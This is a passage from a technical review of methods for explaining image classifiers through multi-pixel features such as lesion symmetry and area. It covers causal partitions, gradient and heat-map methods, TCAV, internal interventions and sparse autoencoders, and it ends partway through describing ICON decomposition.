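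Kinney and Watson argue that the method makes the wrong distinctions. In their invented example, smokers of Marlboro die before the age of 50 with probability 0.026 and smokers of other brands with probability 0.024. The definition requires exactly equal probabilities, so the method puts the two brands in different classes, though they are the same for most purposes. The method can also group outcomes, and here it merges death before 50 with death after 90 because the two are equally probable for every kind of smoker. Kinney and Watson propose grouping causes by how useful they are to someone with stated preferences. But this rule produces only two groups of causes, the best options and all the rest, however bad some of the rest may be.

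The causal partition provides an exact test for features people have named. Setting a feature to a value is unambiguous only if all pictures with that value belong to the same causal class. Symmetry fails this test for the border-length model. Chalupka and colleagues prove that the causal partition is the coarsest one that keeps all the information about effects, and that any other partition is either finer or makes some manipulations ambiguous. If a classifier responds to several properties, nearly every feature on a dermatologist's list will therefore fail the test. The method removes the ambiguity, but it gives a dermatologist who asked about symmetry an answer about a different feature.

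### Later work on learned macro-variables

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* offers a partial remedy by studying a richer behaviour than a single yes or no. The system is a simulated population of 100 neurons that respond to pictures of bars. A horizontal bar produces a pulse of joint activity with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar produces a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. The algorithm recovered four classes of pictures and four classes of responses from 10,000 pictures and the responses to them, with no prior information about bars, pulses or rhythms.

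If one asks only about the pulse, these four classes merge into two, pictures with a horizontal bar and pictures without one. The vertical bar is not a cause of the pulse by this standard, because a picture with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0 or 0.8, depending on whether it also has a horizontal bar. Separate features can emerge from one partition in this way. However, Chalupka and colleagues note that almost all systems have no such simpler causes, so finding some is a sign of independent mechanisms.

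The El Niño study applied the method to 13,140 maps each of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues set the number of classes to four for each type of map. In one temperature class, about 75% of the maps were more than 0.5 °C above normal in the region that defines El Niño. In another, about 85% were more than 0.5 °C below normal there, which matches La Niña. Grouping the temperature maps without regard to wind did not find El Niño. So a learned feature can match one that scientists had already named. However, the data were observational, so the study does not show that these classes are causal.

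Other researchers start with proposed high-level variables, or macro-variables, and ask when they form a valid causal model of the underlying details. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes a setting in which averages of many variables form such a model. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) argues, however, that in real life the effect of changing an average often depends so much on how one changes it that even a weak consistency condition may be hard to find.

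In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), constructive abstractions divide the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (2023) also uses separate groups when learning the high-level causes of a chosen outcome, and *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) extends that approach to programs that learn by trial and error. Separate groups suit features that occupy different parts of a picture, but not a lesion's area and symmetry, which are computed from the same pixels.

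In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) allow groups to overlap. To identify the high-level variables, they assume that each has at least one low-level variable that feeds into it alone, and at least one that it alone influences. Some neurons may meet this condition, but every pixel that contributes to a lesion's area also contributes to its symmetry. In simulations, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones when at least one of the two kinds of mechanism was linear. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random mixtures of the true variables reached 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where the paper reports that comparison.

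One can also keep an ambiguous variable and define what setting it means. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, replace an intervention on such a variable with a random draw from all the detailed interventions that fit it, weighted by how often each occurs in the given circumstances. In their example, a cheap insurance plan is either good and pays 90% of claims, or bad and pays 10%. Choosing "a cheap plan" then gives a 74% chance of payment at a company where four in five cheap plans are good, and a 26% chance where only one in five is.

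This is the weighted answer that Spirtes and Scheines considered for total cholesterol, applied to whole causal models. For a skin lesion, "make it asymmetric" would mean averaging over the asymmetric lesions in some collection of photographs. The answer would then depend on the collection as well as the classifier, so two hospitals could get different effects of asymmetry from the same classifier. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) also samples the detailed interventions that fit a high-level one, to measure how well a high-level model matches the system. *From Local to Cluster* (2026) avoids the problem by defining high-level effects in terms of interventions on all the detailed variables, which for a picture means specifying every pixel.

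Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to medical images. Their model predicts the next frames of an ultrasound video from planned movements and groups parts of the image by their predicted responses. They treat the groups as tools for prediction and caution that neither the planned movements nor interventions inside the model guarantee that the model has identified the true causal variables.

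## What gradients and heat maps say about such features

One could keep the dermatologist's feature, instead of replacing it with one defined by its effects, and ask how fast the classifier's output changes as the feature changes. For single pixels, the gradient ∇F gives this rate. It lists how much the output F would change per unit of brightness at each pixel, and any software for training neural networks can compute it. It also avoids confounding, because it measures the effect of changing a pixel rather than a correlation across pictures. For many features, one can calculate a rate of change even if no neuron calculates the feature. Reimers and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that gradients are no help with a feature such as symmetry because, without such a neuron, "we cannot calculate a gradient". However, there are infinitely many rates to choose from.

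### One feature, many rates of change

Suppose a picture changes gradually along a path x(t), and let ẋ be the list of speeds at which its pixels change. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate ∇F·ẋ and the feature at the rate ∇φ·ẋ. Here ∇φ is the gradient of the feature, and the dot means multiplying the two lists pixel by pixel and adding up the products. As long as the feature changes at all, the change in output per unit of the feature is

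(∇F·ẋ) / (∇φ·ẋ).

If ∇F = λ∇φ for some scalar λ, this ratio equals λ for every path. This happens when the output depends on the picture only through φ, so that F = h(φ) and λ is the ordinary derivative h′(φ).

If ∇F is not a multiple of ∇φ, some direction v changes the output but, to a first approximation, not the feature. We can add any amount of v to a path, which changes the numerator of the fraction but not the denominator, so the ratio can take any value.

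A four-pixel image illustrates this. Let φ be the mean brightness of the pixels, and let the model's output be the brightness of the fourth pixel. Each of the following edits raises φ by 0.1.

| Edit | Change in the mean | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
| raise all four pixels by 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| raise only the first pixel, by 0.4 | +0.1 | 0 |
| raise only the fourth pixel, by 0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
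| raise the first three by 0.2 and lower the fourth by 0.2 | +0.1 | −0.2 |

The same thing happens with shapes. Take the model whose output rises by 0.01 per pixel of border length, and a rectangular lesion of 44.4 by 28.3 pixels. Adding 100 pixels of area by extending the long side raises the output by 0.071. Adding them by extending the short side raises it by 0.045. Neither number is "the" effect of area. (A property gradient, which experimenters measure by editing a picture step by step, is likewise a rate along one chosen path.)

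If a unit computed the feature, one could take the derivative of the output with respect to that unit's activation while holding the other units in its layer fixed. The network would then determine what stays the same. The claim by Reimers and colleagues is partly right, because without such a unit someone has to decide what else may change when the feature changes.

### Picking the direction of steepest increase

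Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, propose a rule for that decision. They prove that every smooth way of turning values of a feature into pictures has a derivative with two parts. One part is the same for all of them. The other is arbitrary and has no effect on the feature to a first approximation. To change the colour of an object, for example, one can change only the colour, or change the colour and also the shape in any way one likes. Bai and colleagues set the arbitrary part to zero. The picture then moves in the direction ∇φ/‖∇φ‖², where ‖∇φ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ∇φ. The feature rises at a rate of 1, and the output changes at the rate

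(∇φ·∇F) / ‖∇φ‖².

This is the best reply to the claim that no gradient exists. It needs only the two gradients and gives a single number. In the four-pixel example, it selects the edit that raises all the pixels equally, and the number is 1.

But the model in that example ignores the first three pixels, so it does not use the mean, and the formula still gives a nonzero effect. The formula gives zero only if ∇F and ∇φ are perpendicular, and the gradients of two features computed from the same pixels rarely are.

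The rule is also a version of the smallest-edit rule, with size measured by the sum of squared pixel changes, so it has the same weakness. Recording the fourth pixel on a scale from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 leaves the picture and the model unchanged, but it lowers the formula's answer from 1 to 4/13, or about 0.31. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on how the input is represented.

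With several features, one can apply the formula to each separately or to all of them jointly, and the answers can differ greatly. Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, one feature is x₁ and the other is x₁ + 0.1x₂. Their effects are 1 and 1.09 when calculated separately, but −9 and 10 when calculated jointly, because raising the first feature by 1 without changing the second means lowering x₂ by 10. Bai and colleagues recommend the separate calculation because it agrees better with people's labels. That agreement is a reason to find its answers plausible, but it is little evidence about the classifier.

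Even someone who accepts the rule can apply it to only some of the features on a dermatologist's list. It works fairly well for grey-level variance within a fixed outline. The derivative with respect to pixel i is 2(gᵢ − ḡ)/A, so the rule brightens pixels brighter than the lesion's mean and darkens those below it. This increases the contrast without changing the area or the mean. However, the rule can only exaggerate an existing pattern. In a lesion of uniform colour, ∇φ is zero, so the formula divides by zero, even though adding one dark spot would raise the variance.

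Gradients work even less well for counts and scores, such as the number of colours in a lesion, its symmetry score and its area in pixels. These stay the same under almost every tiny change in brightness and then jump, so their derivative is either zero or undefined. Bai and colleagues avoid this by training a second network to predict the feature and differentiating that network instead. But the change that most increases a network's estimate of asymmetry may be faint noise that doesn't affect the lesion's actual symmetry. The formula also doesn't keep the edited picture within the range of natural images.

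A derivative also describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a melanoma score depends on a single feature φ between 0 and 1, and rises along the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−20(φ − 0.5))). At φ = 0.8 the score is 0.998 and its derivative is 0.05. Lowering φ to 0.2 would reduce the score to 0.002, but extrapolating from the derivative gives a drop of about 0.03. The derivative is small because the curve has nearly levelled off at φ = 0.8, even though the score depends entirely on φ.

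### How heat maps are made

Most people encounter gradients as heat maps, which give each pixel or region a relevance score for one prediction. In the simplest kind, a pixel's score is the absolute value of its entry in ∇F.

Integrated gradients was designed for scores that have levelled off. It averages the gradient over pictures on the straight line from a baseline, often a black image, to the original picture, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's change in value from the baseline to the original. The straight line is only one possible path between them.

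Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network, where each channel still has a coarse grid of activations. It weights each channel by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero.

Occlusion, the covering of parts of a picture, needs no gradient at all. Sliding a grey box across the whole picture turns the drops in the score into a map. A grey box is itself an unusual thing to find in a photograph, so Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced patches with plausible content instead. Their method, prediction difference analysis, takes a patch of, say, 10 by 10 pixels and draws ten replacements from a statistical model of how such patches depend on the pixels around them. It averages the classifier's predictions over the ten versions. The patch's relevance is

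log₂ odds(with the patch) − log₂ odds(without it),

where the odds are p/(1 − p). If the probability of "melanoma" is 0.8 with the original patch and averages 0.5 without it, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the relevance is 2. A negative value means that the patch counted against the class. Each pixel receives the average over all the patches that contain it.

Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a pixel now scores highly only if it matters to the prediction and is hard to guess from its neighbours. They consider this an improvement, and in everyday photographs their maps did concentrate more on the object. But it can be a drawback for a multi-pixel feature. In the middle of an evenly brown lesion, the replacement patches would also be brown, so the map would show little relevance there even if the classifier relied on the lesion's mean colour.

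### What a map of relevance leaves out

A heat map gives one number for each place in an image, but many features are not located at any one place. Reimers and colleagues give the example of an object's position. If a classifier is more confident about a computer mouse when it is in the lower half of a photograph, a heat map will still highlight the mouse wherever it is. Comparing the classifier's scores across many photographs could reveal the effect of position, but the evidence would then come from the scores rather than the heat maps.

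A heat map also cannot separate properties of the same region. Two species of sparrow differ in the yellow patches between the eye and the bill. Reimers and colleagues note that a map can highlight these patches but cannot distinguish their colour from their size. Covering a patch doesn't separate the two properties either, because it removes both.

Symmetry is a relation between regions. As an example, two models each take a row of four pixels as input. The symmetry model outputs −(x₁ − x₄)² − (x₂ − x₃)², which is highest when the row matches its mirror image. The brightness model outputs 0.4(x₁ + x₄). The maps below are for the symmetric row 0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9, and occlusion replaces pixels with a grey of 0.5.

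| | Gradient map | Occlusion map |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry model | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.16, 0, 0, 0.16 |
| Brightness model | 0.4, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.16, 0, 0, 0.16 |

The symmetry model depends only on symmetry, but its gradient map is blank because its output is at a maximum. The symmetry and brightness models have identical occlusion maps. If the last pixel is 0.7 instead of 0.9, their gradient maps are also identical in absolute value. An experimenter could distinguish the models by covering both outer pixels at once, which would lower the output of the brightness model but not of the symmetry model. However, this experiment is designed to test for symmetry, so the experimenter must already suspect it.

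Heat maps can still help researchers decide where to look. If they highlight the coloured patches next to the lesions in many pictures, that is a reason to paint over the patches and check whether the model's output changes. Reimers and colleagues recommend heat maps for this purpose. A map can highlight the lesion, and another method can then test its shape, symmetry or mean colour.

### How reliable the maps are

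Even a heat map used just to suggest where to look must reflect the model to be useful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of this. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

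Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. For integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of a bird from the original picture remained visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomized network's map for a real explanation.

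Reimers and colleagues cite related work from 2018 as showing that random networks produce similar maps to trained ones. This claim is too broad for heat maps in general, because *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the methods that leave the gradient unmodified during the backward pass were sensitive to random weights.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement, and recent results are not encouraging. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it was absent. Networks trained under the first condition clearly used the watermark. They rated a random dog picture more likely to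 show a dog than a random cat picture 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time once the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

The heat maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients. Whatever the network had learned, all five gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance when a watermark was present. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the network had trained on informative or uninformative watermarks explained 2% or 3%. When Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness scale so that dark pixels had high values, the pictures looked exactly the same, but two of the methods assigned less importance to the area with a watermark than without one.

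A second experiment tested brightness, a property of the whole image. Clark and colleagues made vehicles brighter and animals darker in half of the training pictures, then measured how much importance the maps gave to lightness as opposed to hue and saturation. For four of the five methods, the importance given to lightness depended on how bright the test picture was, and hardly on whether brightness had been a clue in training.

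Some of the importance these maps gave the watermark may be deserved, since networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures that had one. The five methods did not include plain gradients or Grad-CAM, the two that had passed the earlier tests. Still, a user would have learned almost nothing from these maps about whether a network used the watermark to recognise dogs.

Grad-CAM has problems too. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks of different designs, using 1,000 photographs with exact outlines of the objects. They ranked the methods by how often the highest point of the map fell within a box around the object. The rankings for different networks had an average correlation of only 0.35, so a method that does well on one network may do badly on another. Of the six methods they scored against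 the exact outlines, none placed more than 60% of its total relevance on the object. On one network, Grad-CAM placed only 27% there, compared with 18% for a random map. Relevance outside the object is not necessarily a mistake, since the classifier may be using the background, but a dermatologist still can't assume that the classifier used the bright part of a map.

### Directions inside the network

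*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that starts from a feature the user chooses. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the activation direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Because v is a weighted combination of units, no single unit has to compute stripes.

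For each zebra picture, the method computes ∇h·v, the derivative along v of the zebra score h, where h is a function of the layer's activations. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. Any two sets of pictures produce some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

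The idea extends to measurements as well as features like stripes, which are either present or absent in the example pictures. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (2019) applies it to the area of cell nuclei in tissue images. It fits a linear regression that predicts the area from the activations, then takes the derivative along the fitted direction. One could treat the area of a lesion the same way. The method therefore provides a gradient for a multi-pixel feature that no known unit computes. However, the path runs through activations instead of pixels, and there may be no picture that produces the activations along it.

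Bai and colleagues show that when a feature is a linear function of the activations, their formula gives the same derivative as TCAV, apart from its scale. They compared the two methods on photographs of birds with labels for 112 attributes, such as the shape of the bill. Their method placed 98% of the attributes that a bird had among the 30 it ranked most important, while TCAV placed between 61% and 73%, depending on the network. But a method can score well on this measure by naming attributes that the bird has, whether or not the classifier used them.

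Correlation between features is a more serious problem for both kinds of direction. Kim and colleagues trained a direction for the concept "CEO" and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were pinstripes, presumably because the direction had picked up the suits and ties in the example pictures, which tend to accompany CEOs but aren't part of the concept.

The classifier for the 200 invented lesions from the beginning used colour variance and ignored asymmetry, but asymmetry can still get the maximum TCAV score. Suppose one of the classifier's layers encodes only colour variance, and the melanoma score rises with it. A linear classifier trained to detect asymmetry from this layer can only use colour variance, and it will be right for 150 of the 200 lesions. The concept activation vector for asymmetry therefore points towards higher colour variance. The derivative of the melanoma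 score along this vector is positive for every melanoma, so the TCAV score for asymmetry is 1.

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) found this in a network trained to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. Recolouring the bars without altering anything else did not change the network's predictions, yet TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. When each class had equal numbers of red and green bars, TCAV's score correctly showed that colour was unimportant. The misleading score may be partly due to TCAV counting every positive derivative equally, even a negligible one.

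The significance test does not guard against a correlation in the example pictures, because the correlation remains when one draws new random pictures for comparison. It would help to choose examples so that the asymmetric and symmetric lesions have the same mix of colour variances. The linear classifier in the invented case could then do no better than chance, and the experimenter would see that the layer holds no information about asymmetry. But this requires enough lesions with unusual combinations of asymmetry and colour variance, and it balances only the properties that the experimenter thought to measure.

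## Intervening on neurons and directions inside the network

TCAV uses a derivative, so it estimates how a tiny step along a direction would change the score. With access to the network's weights, an experimenter can take a step of any size and measure how the output changes. No pixels change, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose between cutting a disc in half and cutting a slot in its edge. But they still have to choose what to change inside the network, which brings back several of the same problems.

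### How an internal edit works

A network computes its layers one after another, so one can stop after any layer, overwrite some of its activations and let the remaining layers run:

1. Run the network on a picture, and record the output and the activations in one layer.
2. Replace the activation of one unit with another value. If the value is zero, researchers call this ablation. It can also be the unit's average, or its activation for a different picture.
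3. Calculate the remaining layers from the edited activations.
4. Compare the new output with the recorded one.

To edit an activation direction instead of a unit, let h be the list of activations in the layer and v a direction of length 1. The picture's position along the direction is v·h. To set it to t, one replaces h with

h + (t − v·h)v,

which leaves everything perpendicular to v as it was.

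A unit has its own equation in the network, so do(unit = value) is well defined, unlike do(symmetry = 1). Suppose one unit's activation is the length of a lesion's border and another's is its area, both in hundreds of pixels, and the output equals the first activation. The activations are 1.257 and 12.57 for the disc of radius 20, and 1.028 and 6.28 for the disc that edit A cut in half. Copying only the first activation from the half-disc into the run on the whole disc lowers the output by 0.23, while copying only the second leaves it unchanged. So the output depends on border length and not on area, which edit A could not show because it changed both.

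### GAN Dissection

Few networks have such convenient units. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) made the best-known attempt to find out what units do by switching them on and off. In *GAN Dissection*, they studied generators, which are networks that turn a list of random numbers into a picture of, say, a church or a conference room. They first looked for units that were active where a particular type of object appeared in the picture. In a generator of dining rooms, 31 of the 512 units in one layer matched tables or parts of tables.

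A match doesn't show that a unit produces tables, so Bau and colleagues forced sets of units off, by setting them to zero, and on, by setting them to a fixed value typical of the object. They define the average causal effect of a set of units U on an object class c as

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)].

Here x_i is the picture with the units forced on, x_a is the picture with the units forced off, and s_c marks the pixels that a separate segmentation program labels as class c. E is the average over random pictures and locations. If trees covered 30% of the pixels with the units on and 5% with them off, the effect would be 0.25. Bau and colleagues then divide by the share of pixels that the class normally covers, so that effects on rare and common objects can be compared.

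Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to try, so they gave each unit a degree of intervention between 0 and 1 and adjusted these numbers to make the effect large while keeping the interventions small. When they ablated 20 units chosen for one type of object in conference rooms, most of the people, curtains or windows disappeared, but tables and chairs only became smaller and sparser. They suggest that the generator, which was trained on conference rooms, has learned that these rooms always contain chairs.

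Forcing 20 door units on produced a door where a building could plausibly have one, with a size, orientation and style that suited the building. It produced no door in the sky or on a tree. The edit was for a door to be present, and the rest of the network determined its size. Someone interested in the door's area could not have controlled it, but could have measured it in the finished picture, which isn't possible with a classifier because it produces no picture.

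### From object classes to areas and shapes

An internal edit can test a multi-pixel feature, such as a lesion's area, only under demanding conditions. The network must have a unit or direction that computes the area and carries no other information. The edit must leave the layer in a state that some real picture could produce. The experimenter also needs a way to check what the edit changed.

A layer can contain information about a feature without having a variable for it. As Bau and colleagues point out, the activations in a generator's layer contain all the information needed to determine which objects the picture will show, so the question is how they encode it. Even when a property can be read from a direction, that direction may have no influence on the output. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports this for a network that analyses particle-detector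 data.

In a network that estimates a particle's direction, removing or amplifying several features that could be reliably read from its activations did not change the estimate. Intervening on one feature related to brightness did change it, but not in the way expected if a larger value represented more brightness to the network.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) searches a melanoma classifier for features similar to those on the dermatologist's list. It uses a second model, trained on skin lesions, to match the classifier's components with phrases such as "asymmetric lesion", "ragged border" and "large lesion". Some components matched irregular streaks, which count towards melanoma, and others matched a regular border, which counts against it. The search also found components for blue plasters and reddened skin, which the classifier relied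 on for its "other" category. A matching phrase is a good reason to examine a component, but it does not show that the component's activation rises with the lesion's area in pixels, or that it would stay the same if only the colour changed.

Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, object that neurons often encode several properties at once. Ablating a unit that responds to both large lesions and dark ones would remove both kinds of information, so the change in output could be due to either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) proposes measuring this problem with ablation specificity, which is the drop in the target feature divided by the average change in all the others. If the target falls by 0.6 and the others change by 0.05 on average, the specificity is 12. A value near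 1 means the edit damages all the features about equally. Computing it requires knowing what the other features are, which is possible in a small artificial network but rarely in a large one.

People are not very good at working out what a unit responds to. Feature visualisation, a popular aid in the 2010s, starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the unit is as active as possible. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such images help people predict the effect of an intervention. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit, then two copies of a photograph with a square covering a different place in each. They had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. With feature visualisations they were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% with no example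 images and 50% for guessing. They did about as well (66% to 67%) with ordinary photographs that strongly activated the unit, with blurred photographs, and with a mixture of photographs and visualisations. The study covered only one older network, but it gives a reason not to name a unit after a few striking pictures.

### States that no picture produces

Editing a unit can give misleading results even if the unit computes exactly one feature. In the network with one unit for border length and one for area, copying the half-disc's border length into the run on the whole disc produced a border of 102.8 pixels around an area of 1,257. No such shape exists, because an area of 1,257 pixels needs a border of at least 125.7. The edit did no harm because the output depended only on the border-length unit. If a later layer calculated the border index from the two units, it would get 1.49, although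 the index of a real shape cannot exceed 1. Training does not ensure that the network handles such a value sensibly.

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, argued that the activations in a layer are correlated in complicated ways, so overwriting them directly without accounting for the correlations may create a combination that no input could produce. They instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses the activations into a few maps and then reconstructs the activations from those maps. If one edits a map, the reconstruction should restore the usual correlations. But if area and border length usually rise together, restoring their correlation means changing the border along with the area, which makes the edit more realistic but less specific. The same happens when one edits a picture.

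A network may also undo an edit. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) examined an image-generating network in which the viewing direction corresponds to an angle in a plane of activations. Rotating the plane by 180° should have reversed the viewing direction. One block of layers later, the angle was about 90° from both the old and new directions, and subsequent blocks restored the old one. The network did carry the direction mostly through this plane, since removing other parts of the activations hardly affected the direction. An experimenter who looked only at the final picture could have missed the plane's role, because writing a new direction into it did not give control of the scene.

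A zero effect can come from the arithmetic of the edit. In one test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a direction pointed the opposite way from the feature it matched, so trying to switch the feature on pushed its value below zero. The next step of the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.

Researchers can also edit a direction in more than one way, for example by removing it or exchanging it for another. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) compared four such operations on models that answer questions about pictures. How much the answers changed depended on both the operation and the directions selected. Internal interventions can therefore be ambiguous too, and a reader who is told the results of only one operation is in the same position as someone who has seen only edit A.

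Penzel and Denzler argue that editing activations may introduce confounding that nobody notices, because the edit cannot simply be displayed like an edited photograph. With a photograph, a dermatologist could see that the edit had also darkened the lesion.

### Properties that the model never learned

Penzel and Denzler consider another limitation more important. If a network has not learned a property, its internal activations contain no information about it. Two pictures that differ only in that property can then produce identical activations. A clinic may particularly want to confirm that a classifier ignores a property such as the patient's skin tone, but if the classifier does ignore it, an internal intervention has no variable to edit.

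If a layer contains no information about a property, it cannot pass any on, and the missing variable is itself the answer. But failing to find a direction doesn't prove that the information is absent. The network may encode the property in a way that the search missed, for example in a non-linear combination of units.

A search can also lead to the opposite mistake by finding a direction for a property that the network ignores, as it did for asymmetry with the 200 invented lesions. There, making a lesion asymmetric while keeping its colour variance the same would leave the melanoma score unchanged. That edit would test whether asymmetry itself affects the score, although one such result would not prove that the classifier ignores asymmetry everywhere.

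### Sparse autoencoders

Much recent work tries to find better variables than single units. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations h as

h ≈ b + f₁n₁ + f₂n₂ + … ,

where b is a constant, each nⱼ is a direction and each fⱼ is the strength of that direction in the current picture. There are usually many more directions than units. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises large strengths, so that most of them are zero for any one input. Researchers call the directions features and hope that each carries a single property. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, present them as a way to form a hypothesis about a vision model and then test it by changing the feature.

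The reconstruction loses some information, but often not much. When *Mammo-SAE* (2025) replaced a breast-cancer model's activations with their reconstructions, the model's ability to rank images by the presence of a mass or suspicious calcification fell by less than 2%.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many features have a specific effect. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, so it can take a list of words and assign each one a probability as a description of a picture. They set one feature at a time to a very high value throughout the picture and recorded how the probabilities changed. They gave each feature a score, which is about 1/n if the feature moves all the probability evenly onto n words. Of 12,000 features in one layer, 1,322 scored above 0.10, the score for an even spread over ten words.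 About 100 moved all the probability onto a single word, such as "dragon".

Individual neurons were about as likely as features to be steerable, but there are far fewer of them. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and features in that layer, neurons reached about 50 of 5,000 words and features about 550. This is good evidence that an experimenter need not find one neuron per property. It is weaker evidence that a feature carries only one property, because a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two related words. Other features affected hundreds or thousands of words or had almost no effect. Joseph and colleagues suggest that some of these may normally work with others, in which case raising one alone would push the activations outside their usual range.

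Size and shape are also difficult to edit inside the network. CLIP's image network divides a picture into square patches and calculates a separate list of activations for each. If a feature is active in every patch that contains part of a lesion, the lesion's area corresponds to the number of those patches and its symmetry to their arrangement. To double the area, the experimenter would have to choose additional patches in which to activate the feature, which again means choosing between differently shaped edits.

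Later layers combine information from different patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) inserted patches into a picture in order of their estimated influence on a feature, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster than when the patches where the feature was most active were inserted first. An activation in one part of the picture can therefore be caused by another part. A feature that computed symmetry would also behave this way, but the result doesn't show that any feature computes symmetry.

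Colour seems easier to isolate. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that a single direction for a colour could change the colour a model reported for objects of various shapes. In three models, across 36 combinations of colour and shape, the directions for two combinations were more similar if they shared a colour or a shape. However, these directions are for named colours and shapes, and a direction for "red" does not represent the variance of a lesion's colour.

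### Turning an internal edit back into a picture

*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the complaint that nobody can see an internal edit. The method changes the strength of one sparse feature in the patches where it is most active, then passes the edited activations to a decoder, a separate network that turns patch activations into a picture. In bird photographs, two features can be active in nearly the same places, but decoding the edits revealed that one represents the presence of a pattern and the other its density. Density is a property of many pixels, so this example is closer than a named object to the features dermatologists ask about.

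To test whether the decoded pictures help in general, Gu and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. They selected 1,000 features and used five pairs of photographs for each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for features of one image network, DINOv3.

| Evidence given to the language model | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | Everyday objects (ImageNet) |
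|---|---|---|---|
| a written description of the feature | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| photographs with high activation | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| the same, plus decoded edits | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| photographs with high and low activation | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| the same, plus decoded edits | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

The decoded edits added between one and two points for birds and cars but made the answers slightly worse for everyday objects. Adding photographs with low activation helped more. The edits therefore contain some information that photographs lack, but not much.

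A decoded picture is also only as reliable as the decoder. If an edit produces activations that no photograph would, the decoder still returns a picture, and a plausible one may hide the problem. This decoder accepts only patch activations, so it can't directly turn the network's summary of the whole picture into an image, although that summary is where one would most expect to find a lesion's overall size. Gu and colleagues work around this by finding the patch features that most influence a summary feature and editing them together, so the picture shows the combined effect of several changes.

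### Dividing a layer's variance among correlated features

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, address the correlations between features without editing anything. They ask how much of the variance in a layer's activations each property explains once the other properties and the true label have had their share. A property needs only a number or category for each picture, so a measured area or symmetry score would do, and no unit has to compute it. ICON works as follows:

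1. Record the layer's activations for a few hundred pictures, along with every available property and the true label.
2. Find the weighted combination of properties and the activation direction that vary together most strongly. Subtract them and repeat until a new pair adds very little.
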